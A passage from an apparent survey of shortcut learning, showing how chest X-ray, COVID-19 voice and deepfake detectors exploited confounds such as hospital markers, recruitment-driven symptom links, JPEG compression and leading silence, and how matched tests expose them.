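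Using a single hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Another network identified whether portable Mount Sinai X-rays came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images.

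### Changing only the prevalence

To test whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients each, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. Prevalence was 5% in every set, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They then trained a network on each set and tested it on new images from the same mix and on the Indiana images.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
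|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When prevalence was equal at the hospitals, the internal and external AUCs were almost the same. As the hospitals' rates moved apart, the internal AUC rose by up to 0.16, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The Indiana AUCs fell, but with only 39 positive images, their confidence intervals overlap heavily, so it is less certain that the skewed data made the networks worse.

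The experiment is strong evidence for a shortcut because the researchers controlled how strong the shortcut was, whereas an ordinary comparison between hospitals changes the machines, the patients and the labelling all at once.

### COVID-19 detectors built from separate collections

Developers of early COVID-19 detectors often took positive and negative images from different sources. Soneson and colleagues simulated this situation, in which batch and group match completely, with gene-expression data.

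DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built detectors in the same way. Their positives came from a repository of 408 X-rays gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Their negatives came from ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used. They assembled a second dataset, which they expected to be safer, from the Valencia region of Spain. Its 96,270 negatives came from one hospital, and its 1,596 positives came from several hospitals in the same region at a different time.

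DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. Internal AUCs were 0.992 and 0.995, but external AUCs were 0.76 and 0.70, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over chance. Training on the regional dataset did not prevent this drop any better than training on the one assembled from papers and websites.

The researchers tested two other possible causes of the drop. Large networks might be especially prone to learning shortcuts, but a smaller network and a simple logistic regression showed the same gap. The labels might also mean different things, because scientific papers tend to print X-rays that show the disease clearly, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests. Some infected people have normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of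 COVID-19. These checks make shortcuts the most likely explanation, though real signs of disease may also have looked different on other machines.

Some correction methods train a network to ignore an image's source, but like the batch correction in that simulation, they can't help when source and diagnosis coincide, so the problem has to be fixed during data collection. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating institution supply both positive and negative cases.

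Later evidence supports assembling the data more carefully. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that are each trained to detect one kind of shortcut. They could separate positive X-rays from negative ones by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

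### Finding the cues

To find out what their detectors used, DeGrave and colleagues began with saliency maps, which assign each pixel a share of the network's output. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares an image *x* with reference images *x′*, here COVID-negative images from the training set. For pixel *i* it calculates

φᵢ(*x*) = E[(*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) × ∂*f*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*))/∂*x*ᵢ],

where *f* is the network's output and α is a random number between 0 and 1. In effect, the method blends the reference image gradually into the real one and records how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. It then multiplies that response by how much the pixel changed, and averages over many references.

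The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists normally check for signs of COVID-19.

The researchers then trained generative adversarial networks (GANs) to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and vice versa. In a GAN, one network alters images while another learns to distinguish the results from real ones. These GANs also had to restore the original when converting an image back, which discourages unnecessary changes. The GANs changed the opacity of the lungs, as real disease does, but they also added or removed text markers and changed the brightness of the image borders, which depends partly on how the patient was positioned.

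The detectors usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so they must have responded to something the GANs changed. But the GANs changed the lungs and the markers together, so this test can't separate their effects.

Editing one feature of an X-ray at a time separates the effects of different features. In one example, the researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's score rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in log odds, which raised the network's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one in two. The positive image's score fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of almost 99%, so the marker was not the only feature the network used.

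As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. No random swap lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. They also moved the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners, where they usually appear in the positive images. The predicted probability of a positive diagnosis rose from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120, but the image would still be classified as negative.

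### How much depends on the saliency maps

Researchers disagree about how much to trust saliency maps. Zech and colleagues call heat maps "inexact". A map shows which areas of an image affect the output, but not which property of those areas matters. A bright patch over the lungs could mean that the network detects pneumonia, or that it responds to how bright lung tissue looks on images from a particular scanner. The map can also depend on the reference images used to compute it. DeGrave and colleagues reply that their method has mathematical guarantees about how it assigns credit to pixels, and that their maps looked similar when they took the reference images from the other dataset. That makes the maps more stable, but it doesn't show which property of the highlighted pixels the network uses.

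Zech and colleagues divided the final layer of their hospital classifier into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them could each identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. They took this as evidence that clues to the hospital are spread across the image. But each region in the final layer of a network like this also draws on pixels far outside it, so the count doesn't show that 36 separate parts of an X-ray reveal the hospital.

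We would know even without the maps that the networks could identify the hospital, that skewed prevalence raised only the internal score, and that the COVID-19 detectors did much worse on the other dataset. The results of the marker and shoulder edits also hold, because they come from changing the input and measuring the effect. The maps helped the researchers choose what to edit, but if a map had been misleading, the edit would have had no unusual effect. The claims about the diaphragm and the outline of the heart are weaker because they rest mainly on the maps.

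### External tests with the same flaw

DeGrave and colleagues' external scores may still have been too high. Both of their datasets combined positives from one source with negatives from another, so some artifacts could be correlated with the same diagnosis in both.

In the worked example from the first section, a model that used only the artifact had an AUC of 0.90 on the internal test and 0.50 in production. Suppose its developers assemble an external test set much as they did the training set, and the artifact appears on 70% of its positives and 30% of its negatives. The model's AUC there would be 0.70, and the developers might conclude that it detects the disease but performs worse on images from new equipment.

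An external test therefore exposes a shortcut only if the link between the artifact and the label is weaker in the test data than in the training data. Using data from a new hospital or country doesn't guarantee that.

DeGrave and colleagues found such a shared artifact in how patients were positioned, which differed between positives and negatives in a similar way in both datasets. They also trained networks to predict a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, with AUCs of at least 0.949 even on the dataset not used for training. A COVID-19 detector could therefore use either cue in a new hospital. This would raise its external score only if the cue had the same association with COVID-19 there as in the training data, and the networks' accuracy doesn't prove that a detector used either cue.

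They conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of their detectors' performance, because about half of that performance disappeared in the external test and shared shortcuts explain some of the rest. This estimate is rough, since some of the lost performance may have come from real signs that the networks failed to recognise on unfamiliar images.

Medical practice can create shortcuts that work at almost every hospital. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) by inserting a tube, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show one. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the pneumothorax. Such a network might do well on X-rays from other hospitals that use the same treatment, but miss the condition in new emergency department patients, who have no tube yet and most need the diagnosis.

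### Four public collections compared

X-rays in the large public collections still contain signs of their source. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a network to tell which of four collections an X-ray came from. They used only images taken with the beam entering from the back, so that the view couldn't reveal the source. The network correctly identified the source of 90% of the images from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and at least 99.9% of those from each of the other three.

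They also trained seven types of network to detect five conditions and the absence of any finding. The table gives the average AUCs for one type, DenseNet-161. MIMIC-CXR comes from a Boston hospital, and PadChest is the source of the negative X-rays from Valencia that DeGrave and colleagues used.

| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
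|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

Each internal score, on the diagonal, is the highest in its row. Many external scores are close to chance, a far larger drop than Zech and colleagues found for pneumonia. The exact values are uncertain, because Rafferty and Rajan used only one random seed and the results vary a great deal between networks. For example, a ResNet-101 trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest had an AUC of 0.860, while the closely related ResNeXt-101 had 0.485. Some of the drop could also come from a basic mismatch, such as a difference in how the collections scale brightness.

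Decision thresholds transferred even less well. Rafferty and Rajan chose them on the training collection and left them unchanged. One network trained on ChestX-ray14 had a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.001 on MIMIC-CXR, so it flagged almost every image for almost every label.

The labels can also be wrong. Two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in both collections. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images, so not every disagreement with a label is a labelling error. The same program extracted the labels in both collections from written reports. If it makes the same mistakes in both, a model trained on CheXpert can score higher on MIMIC-CXR by reproducing them.

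### Predicting pneumonia without looking at the lungs

*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much label information can come from the files themselves. It examines a popular set of children's chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia". The dataset's creators divided it into 5,216 training images, 624 test images and only 16 validation images. Some later research groups merged these parts and made their own random split.

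Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier without pixels, using only each image's dimensions and shape, file size, bytes per pixel, colour mode and JPEG quantization tables, which control how much detail compression discards. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which chance is 0.5) was 0.992 in cross-validation within the training images but 0.496 on the official test images.

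Such a high score should have been impossible, just as a classifier should not have been able to identify a gas before its release. The two classes in the training images must have been processed or stored differently. The official split exposes this difference, which a random split of the merged data would hide.

The paper cites two earlier studies that merged the data and reported accuracies of 93.7% and 98.8%. The paper's own best-ranking network, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, reached 85.8% on the official test. The studies differ in more than the split, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the file artifact.

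Vangala and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment proves that a shortcut is available, not that any particular neural network uses it. An image network never receives the file size or the compression tables, but it could still detect their traces, because compression leaves patterns in the pixels and resizing can distort images of different shapes in different ways. However, ViT-B/16 also had an AUC of 0.974 on the official test, where the file-based rule was useless, so it must have learned something else that separates the classes.

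The official test set also differs from the training set. A classifier could tell normal training images from normal test images with an AUC of 0.898, and the AUC for the same comparison on pneumonia images was 0.664. The researchers found no near-identical images across the two sets at their main similarity threshold, and the published data don't show why the sets differ.

This shift matters for any setting that developers choose using the training data. Vangala and colleagues chose a decision threshold using training patients they had set aside for validation. This raised balanced accuracy on the official test by an average of 0.090 over the default threshold of 0.5. Choosing the threshold with the test labels would have added another 0.083, but that wouldn't be a fair evaluation. Even with the validation threshold and an AUC of 0.974, ViT-B/16 detected 99.6% of the pneumonia cases but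 correctly classified only 62.6% of the normal images.

Calibration transferred poorly too. The researchers used temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by one number chosen on validation data. On the official test, the average calibration error fell only from 0.172 to 0.169, and it rose in 9 of 26 runs.

They argue that choices such as how much of the network to retrain and where to set the threshold can matter more than the type of network. They give the spread in AUC among eight pretrained types as 0.026, but their own results range from 0.893 to 0.974, a spread of 0.081. That is larger than the average change of 0.044 from retraining the whole network instead of only its last layer. The claim does hold for the threshold, since moving it raised balanced accuracy by 0.090, while the eight types differed by only 0.060.

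## Voice recordings for COVID-19 and the way volunteers were recruited

Networks learned the wrong patterns from the chest X-ray collections because hospitals made and stored the images differently. They can also learn the wrong patterns from recordings that were all made in the same way, if the volunteers are an unusual mix of people. This is the selection fault from the first section, where most of the patients came from an eye clinic, which linked glasses to disease. A large UK study of COVID-19 and the voice shows how much this fault can inflate a score.

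COVID-19 often causes a cough, and laboratory tests were slow and expensive, so a phone app that detected the infection by sound would have been useful. In *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings*, Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana (2020) gathered coughs from 5,320 people through a website and proposed that a network could identify infected people even if they had no symptoms. They reported 100% sensitivity for that group. In *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022) object that it is unclear whether those people were also in the training data.

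Many similar papers followed. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) found 93 such papers as of July 2022. Of these, 75 reported an AUC or F1 score above 0.75, and 44 reported one above 0.90.

Coppock and colleagues tested the idea on recordings that the UK Health Security Agency had collected for this purpose between March 2021 and March 2022. Volunteers used their own phones or computers to record a short sentence, three sharp breaths out, a single cough and three coughs in a row. The agency linked the recordings to each person's PCR test, whereas most earlier datasets relied on people's own reports of whether they had the virus. After quality checks, the dataset held 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 were infected.

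### How recruitment linked symptoms to infection

*A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19* (Budd, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes two recruitment routes. The first was REACT-1, a survey that tested a random sample of people from health service records. Few of them were infected, so the team also recruited through Test and Trace, the public testing service, to get more positive cases. People used that service if they had symptoms, had been close to an infected person or needed to confirm a positive home test. At first the team mainly invited those who had tested positive.

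The two recruitment routes supplied very different groups of people. Pigoli and colleagues analysed the first 37,018 participants with complete data. Of the 13,199 infected participants, 13,035 came through Test and Trace, while of the 23,819 uninfected participants, 22,857 came through REACT-1. About 97% of the infected participants reported symptoms, compared with 23% of the uninfected.

Statisticians call this selection on a common effect, or collider bias. If two variables both influence whether a person enters a sample, the link between them in the sample can differ from the link in the population, or exist only in the sample. Here the common effect is enrolment, which depended on both infection and symptoms.

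Suppose 2% of 100,000 people are infected, and 65% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected have symptoms. A random survey enrols 1% of all 100,000. A testing service enrols only people with symptoms, taking 40% of those who are infected and 1% of those who are not.

| Group | Population | Enrolled by survey | Enrolled by testing service | All enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, symptoms | 1,300 | 13 | 520 | 533 |
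| Infected, no symptoms | 700 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Not infected, symptoms | 19,600 | 196 | 196 | 392 |
| Not infected, no symptoms | 78,400 | 784 | 0 | 784 |

Among enrolled volunteers, 99% of the infected have symptoms, compared with 33% of the uninfected. The testing service misses infected people without symptoms, so the sample contains almost none of them. This selection raises the correlation between symptoms and infection from 0.15 to 0.61 without any change in the disease.

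The odds ratio shows when this happens. It divides the odds of having symptoms among the infected by the same odds among the uninfected. If *s* is each group's chance of enrolment, with infection as the first subscript and symptoms as the second, then

OR_enrolled = OR_population × (*s*₁₁ × *s*₀₀) / (*s*₁₀ × *s*₀₁).

In the example, the chance of enrolment is 41% for infected people with symptoms, 2% for uninfected people with symptoms and 1% for everyone else. The factor is therefore 20.5, which raises the odds ratio from 7.4 to 152. If infection and symptoms each multiplied the chance of enrolment separately, the factor would be 1 and the odds ratio would stay the same. The odds ratio rises here because the service enrols infected people with symptoms at a much higher rate than the separate effects of infection and symptoms would predict.

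In the real study, the correlation was 0.66 among the enrolled, which Coppock and colleagues compare with 0.15 for a general population with the same proportions as the example. Part of the difference comes from the larger share of infected people in the study. Adding infected people at random, regardless of symptoms, would have raised the correlation to about 0.45. AUC doesn't depend on that share, so it isolates the effect of selection better. A rule that predicts infection whenever a person reports any symptom has an AUC of 0.73 in the general population and 0.85 among the enrolled.

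Recruitment can link infection to other audible traits. The median age of infected participants was 12 years lower than that of uninfected participants, and age affects how a voice sounds. Some of that gap may have existed in the wider population, since older people were more often vaccinated. Pigoli and colleagues point out that an earlier dataset, by Brown and colleagues, took its negatives from countries with few infections at the time, so a model could have used accent to predict infection.

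### Scores before and after matching

Coppock and colleagues fixed their analysis plan in advance and trained three kinds of model on each type of recording. The best results came from a transformer pretrained on unlabelled audio and then trained on recordings of the spoken sentence. The table gives this model's AUCs, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper includes them.

| Test set | Infected | Not infected | AUC |
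|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 3,514 | 6,663 | 0.846 (0.838–0.854) |
| Held-out places, languages and ethnic groups | 3,820 | 7,301 | 0.800 |
| People who joined after 29 November 2021 | 10,315 | 20,509 | 0.818 |
| Matched | 907 | 907 | 0.619 (0.594–0.644) |
| Matched, joined after 29 November 2021 | 2,098 | 2,098 | 0.621 (0.605–0.637) |

The score stayed high on the second and third tests because their participants had been recruited through the same two routes, so symptoms still correlated with infection. These tests were meant to be harder than a random split, and many developers would have accepted them as external tests.

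In the matched test, the team balanced the classes on characteristics that might be audible in people's voices. They grouped participants by recruitment route, ten-year age band, gender and answers to six yes/no items: cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, runny or blocked nose, and any symptom at all. They then kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people in each group.

If *c* stands for all the matched items together, matching makes

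P(*c* | infected) = P(*c* | not infected).

A model that used only *c* would therefore give both classes the same distribution of scores and have an AUC of 0.5. If a model's AUC is higher than that, it must be using something else in the recording.

The audio model's AUC of 0.62 is clearly above chance, and it was similar across groups with different ages and symptoms. Matching the training data as well as the test data made little difference, giving AUCs of 0.635 on the first matched test and 0.604 on the later one. The same model scored lower on coughs than on speech, with 0.577 on three coughs and 0.561 on one.

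Matching can't balance factors that nobody recorded, such as background noise, and a yes/no answer about coughing doesn't capture how bad the cough is. Matching can also remove real effects of the disease. If the virus changes a voice mainly by causing a sore throat, matching on sore throat hides that change. The matched score therefore measures how much information the audio adds to the answers that the team matched on, not how well audio can detect COVID-19. Matching also discards data. The first matched test kept only 1,814 of the 11,121 people in the set it came from.

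### Looking for confounders that nobody measured

The team tried two ways to find out whether the remaining signal came from the infection. Both start from standard acoustic measurements of each recording.

In the first analysis, the researchers compressed the measurements to the 14 combinations that varied most among uninfected people, and trained a deliberately weak classifier on them. They chose the number 14 based on how well such a classifier could tell coughing from laughing. They reasoned that if a classifier that weak still identified an infection correctly, it was probably using a confounder. When they removed the people it had classified correctly, the main model's balanced accuracy fell from 0.594 to 0.51, about chance.

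This is weak evidence, because removing the people one model classifies correctly leaves those who are hard for any similar model to classify. The score could also have fallen if the weak classifier had detected a faint but real sign of infection.

The second method replaced each infected person's recording in the matched test with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. A signal found only in infected people should then disappear. The AUC of the simplest audio model fell from 0.60 to 0.55 rather than to 0.50, and Coppock and colleagues attribute the remaining signal to unmeasured confounders. However, a real effect of the virus could also remain after the swap if it resembles something common in uninfected people, such as hoarseness. The team calls the results of both methods inconclusive.

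### Comparison with a questionnaire

An AUC above 0.5 shows that a model has some information, but a developer also needs to know whether a simpler method, called a baseline, provides the same information when run on the same test. The obvious baseline here is asking people about their symptoms. In a small early study, *Artificial intelligence enabled preliminary diagnosis for COVID-19 from voice cues and questionnaires*, Shimon, Shafat and colleagues (2021) reported 80% accuracy from recordings and 83% from six questions.

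Pigoli and colleagues compared a simple audio classifier with logistic regression on the participants' answers and personal details. The table shows the AUCs.

| Test set | Audio | Answers and personal details |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Held-out places, languages and ethnic groups | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Matched | 0.60 | 0.59 |

After matching, the answers still predicted infection slightly. This may be because the matching left out some symptoms, such as loss of smell, and because people in the same ten-year age band still differ in age.

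The first two tests favour the questionnaire, because recruitment had strengthened the link between symptoms and infection. Coppock and colleagues therefore simulated a general population by drawing participants so that 65% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected had symptoms. They also gave both groups the same age distribution and equal numbers of men and women.

- Audio alone had an AUC of 0.733 (0.717–0.748).
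- Symptoms and personal details had an AUC of 0.757 (0.743–0.771).
- Both together had an AUC of 0.787 (0.772–0.801).

The audio model was about as good as the single question "do you have any symptoms?", which had an AUC of 0.73. The gap between audio and the full questionnaire was wider in an independent dataset, where audio scored 0.68 and the questionnaire 0.79, although that test was small.

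But adding audio did raise the score from 0.757 to 0.787. That rise is too consistent to be chance (*p* ≈ 10⁻¹⁰), so the recordings contained information that the questionnaire missed. With so many participants, even a small gain can produce a *p*-value this low. The gain could also be partly an artifact, because the simulation balanced age, gender and symptoms but not recruitment route. The model could still have used any audible difference between participants recruited through Test and Trace and those recruited through REACT-1.

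### Expected utility

Whether a gain of 0.03 matters depends on what people do with the result. Coppock and colleagues measure this with expected utility, the average benefit of testing one person:

EU = π[(*u*₁₁ − *u*₀₁) × sensitivity + *u*₀₁] + (1 − π)[(*u*₀₀ − *u*₁₀) × specificity + *u*₁₀].

Here π is the share of people who are infected, and *u* is the value of each outcome. The first subscript is the prediction and the second is the true status, where 1 means infected.

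They count value in infections prevented. A correct positive result prevents *R* infections, because the person isolates, but isolation has a cost ε, for example in lost schooling. A false positive brings only the cost. If negative results change nobody's behaviour, the formula reduces to

EU = π(*R* − ε) × sensitivity − (1 − π)ε × (1 − specificity).

The single symptom question has a sensitivity of 0.65, a specificity of 0.80 and an AUC of 0.73. When 2% of people are infected and *R* is 1, asking 1,000 people brings a net benefit equivalent to preventing about 9 infections if isolating one person is as harmful as 0.02 infections. If isolating one person is as harmful as 0.2 infections, the AUC is still 0.73, but the net loss is equivalent to about 29 infections, and it would be better not to ask anyone to isolate on this basis.

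Coppock and colleagues compared the questionnaire with and without audio, and each version had the higher expected utility for some combinations of prevalence, *R* and isolation cost. The version with audio can have lower expected utility despite its higher AUC because AUC summarises performance across every possible threshold, while a screening programme uses only one.

So a voice model can predict infection well and still be of little use if it mostly detects symptoms that people could report themselves. It might be more useful where nobody can ask about symptoms, or where people have a reason to hide them.

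### Work since 2025

Developers still use the UK recordings as a benchmark, often without the matched test. *Adaptive Test-Time Scaling for Zero-Shot Respiratory Audio Classification* (2026) includes them among nine routine classification tasks. *RespiraMFM* (Siam, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combined audio and reported symptoms in a language model with 2.7 billion parameters and reached an AUC of 0.910 on the dataset's official test set. Pigoli and colleagues' logistic regression had scored 0.89 on that same set, which has held-out places and languages, without using any audio.

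Siam and colleagues also tested their model on Coswara, a dataset from India. They report that for infected people with mild or no symptoms, the audio version did better than the version using symptom text, detecting 36% of them compared with 33%. But the audio version wrongly flagged 27% of healthy people, compared with 2% for the text version, so audio alone barely separated mild cases from healthy people. The version using both detected 40% of the mild cases and wrongly flagged under 2% of healthy people, which is better evidence that audio can improve detection.

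Balancing age and gender isn't enough to show that a model detects COVID-19 itself. In *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Audio Models for COVID-19 Detection*, de Brito, de Souza and colleagues (2025) balanced both in Coswara and in COUGHVID, a collection of coughs that people submitted online. Their best AUC was 0.82 within Coswara and 0.63 within COUGHVID, and models trained on one and tested on the other scored between 0.43 and 0.68. They used only healthy people as negatives, so the 0.82 could still come largely from detecting symptoms.

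He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the UK matched test in *Correspondence Is Not Transfer*. They found that recruitment route alone predicts infection with an AUC of 0.997 in the standard training set and 0.50 after matching. They also paired three pretrained audio encoders, left unchanged, with simple classifiers, and these scored only 0.54 to 0.58 on the matched test.

They also examined the training method behind RespiraMFM, in which a network learns to match each recording to a written profile of the speaker's symptoms, age and sex. They compared training on the correct profiles with training on profiles from other people with the same infection status. Correct profiles raised the AUC for predicting a speaker's sex from the network's features by 0.09 to 0.19. When the substitute profiles also came from people of the same sex, correct profiles did not consistently improve disease detection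 on matched tests, either in the UK data or in three other datasets.

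## Detectors of AI-generated media that learned file formats and silence

In the UK voice study, infected and uninfected volunteers recorded themselves in the same way. Developers of detectors for AI-generated images and speech rarely have such well-matched examples. They usually take real examples from an existing collection and fake ones straight from a generator, the model that produces the images or speech. Each class then has its own source, as in the COVID-19 X-ray datasets, and the sources differ in more than whether their examples are real.

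Real and generated images often differ in file format. Most photographs online are JPEG files, whose compression leaves traces in the pixels. A quality factor of up to 100 sets how much detail the compression keeps. Researchers usually store generated images as PNG files, which lose no detail. Generators also produce images in a few fixed sizes, while photographs come in many. The real and generated images may also show different subjects.

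*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) compared six detection datasets. In each one, all or most of the real images had been JPEG-compressed and the generated images had not.

### The JPEG and size cues in GenImage

GenImage, one of the largest of these datasets, combines photographs from ImageNet with images from eight generators, including Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Researchers usually train a detector on one generator's images and test it on all eight. This test is less demanding than it looks, because all eight generators' fakes are uncompressed and a detector can use that same cue throughout.

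Grommelt and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on each generator's subset. When they compressed the generated test images at a quality setting of 95, average accuracy was 53.9%, close to the 50% expected by chance, because the detectors classified most of the fakes as real. The detectors might have treated missing compression as a sign of a fake, or the compression might have destroyed traces left by the generators.

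To separate these explanations, the researchers tested detectors on real photographs of faces stored without compression, which contain no generator traces to destroy. The detector trained on Midjourney images correctly classified 80.5% of the photographs as real before compression, 94.8% after compression at quality 95, and 100% at quality 60. Compression alone therefore made the detector more likely to classify an image as real.

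In a test for the size cue, detectors trained on equally compressed images made more mistakes on real photographs that were close in size to the fakes in their training data. BigGAN, for example, makes images 128 pixels square, and the detector trained on them made most of its mistakes on very small photographs. The detectors rescale every image to 224 pixels square, but rescaling leaves traces that vary with the original size.

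### Training on matched images

The researchers then removed both cues from the training data. They kept only photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and compressed the fakes to match. For the three generators that make images 512 pixels square, they also kept only photographs of about that size and balanced the subjects. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across the eight generators rose by 11 to 12 percentage points.

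| Network | Original training images | Matched training images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.7% | 82.7% |
| Swin-T | 74.1% | 85.8% |

Removing the cues may not account for all of the gain, because the researchers also changed how they cropped the images and compressed the PNG files in the test. But detectors trained on Stable Diffusion did about 7 points worse than before on Wukong, which also generates images 512 pixels square. That drop is hard to explain unless the shared size had inflated the earlier score.

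Matching compression alone improved transfer only slightly. Grommelt and colleagues had not expected any improvement, because the compression cue is present in every subset and should have helped the original detectors transfer. They suggest that some generators imitate the compression traces in their training photographs. The original detectors may then have learned to tell real traces from imitations, which differ between generators.

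Other differences remain after this matching. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a collection of web images, so a detector might learn to separate LAION's style from ImageNet's. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) therefore includes tests on fakes generated from automatic descriptions of real images, so that both sets show similar subjects. Correcting the format is now routine. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compresses GenImage's fakes at quality 96 and describes this as following established protocols.

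### Silence before and after speech

Detectors of fake speech have a similar problem. They are usually benchmarked on datasets from a series of challenges called ASVspoof. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that real recordings in the 2019 dataset had much longer silences at the start and end than many of the fake ones. Speech generators usually produce no such silence, because their developers trim it from the training recordings.

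Researchers in this field report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector wrongly rejects real recordings as often as it wrongly accepts fake ones. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 0%.

Müller and colleagues gave a small network a single number for each recording, the length of the silence before the speech. The network's equal error rate was 15.1%, which corresponds to about 85% accuracy. They then trained three larger networks on the recordings themselves, with and without the silence at either end.

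| Network | Equal error rate with silence | Equal error rate after trimming |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 27.3% |

After trimming, all three did worse than the network that used only the length of the silence. In a separate run, the error rate of an LSTM trained on recordings with the silence left in rose from 7.4% to 35.3% when the researchers trimmed only the test recordings. The error rate of RawNet2, an official baseline for the 2021 challenge, rose from 3.6% to 15.5% when they trimmed its training data.

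Newer models can still use the cue. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) trained a small classifier on the output of each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a speech network pretrained on unlabelled recordings. They tested the classifiers on ASVspoof 2019 and on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures from public sources. The table gives equal error rates for one version of the fourth layer.

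| Training and test audio | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| With silence | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| Trimmed | 6.0% | 15.1% |

Trimming silence quadrupled the error for one layer on the ASVspoof benchmark but lowered it on In-the-Wild, the external test. In-the-Wild has only 54 speakers in each class, so the improvement for this layer could be chance, but the improvement was statistically clear in 11 of the 24 versions tested. A rule based only on silence had an error of 19% to 23% on ASVspoof and 49% to 58% on In-the-Wild, where fake recordings tend to have longer opening silences than real ones.

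More training data won't necessarily remove the silence cue. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) examined ASVspoof 5, a later dataset whose organisers trimmed silence from the evaluation recordings but not the training recordings. Adding its training data to the 2019 set made silence an even better predictor of the label.

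### Deepfake-Eval-2024

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on media that people had come across online. The dataset has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Most of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service for journalists and later the public, or from posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated. Seven labellers traced original sources, looked for signs of AI generation and excluded anything they couldn't classify.

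The researchers tested three open-source detectors for each medium, then fine-tuned them on 60% of the new data and tested them on the rest. They also tested 22 commercial models. The first two AUC columns in the table are averages over the three open-source detectors, and the last two show the best single model.

| Medium | Original test sets | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best after fine-tuning | Best commercial |
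|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their own figures for the three video detectors give a fall of about 41%. The open-source detectors lost nearly all of their ability to separate real media from fake.

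The higher scores after fine-tuning come from an internal test. The commercial audio score is probably somewhat too high, because when labellers couldn't trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors also called it fake.

No commercial model reached 90% accuracy, the figure Chandra and colleagues take as a lower bound for human analysts. They base this figure on labellers disagreeing about fewer than 10% of items, but labellers can agree and still be wrong. The items are also harder than ordinary posts, because users mostly submitted media they already found suspicious.

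### Three causes of the fall

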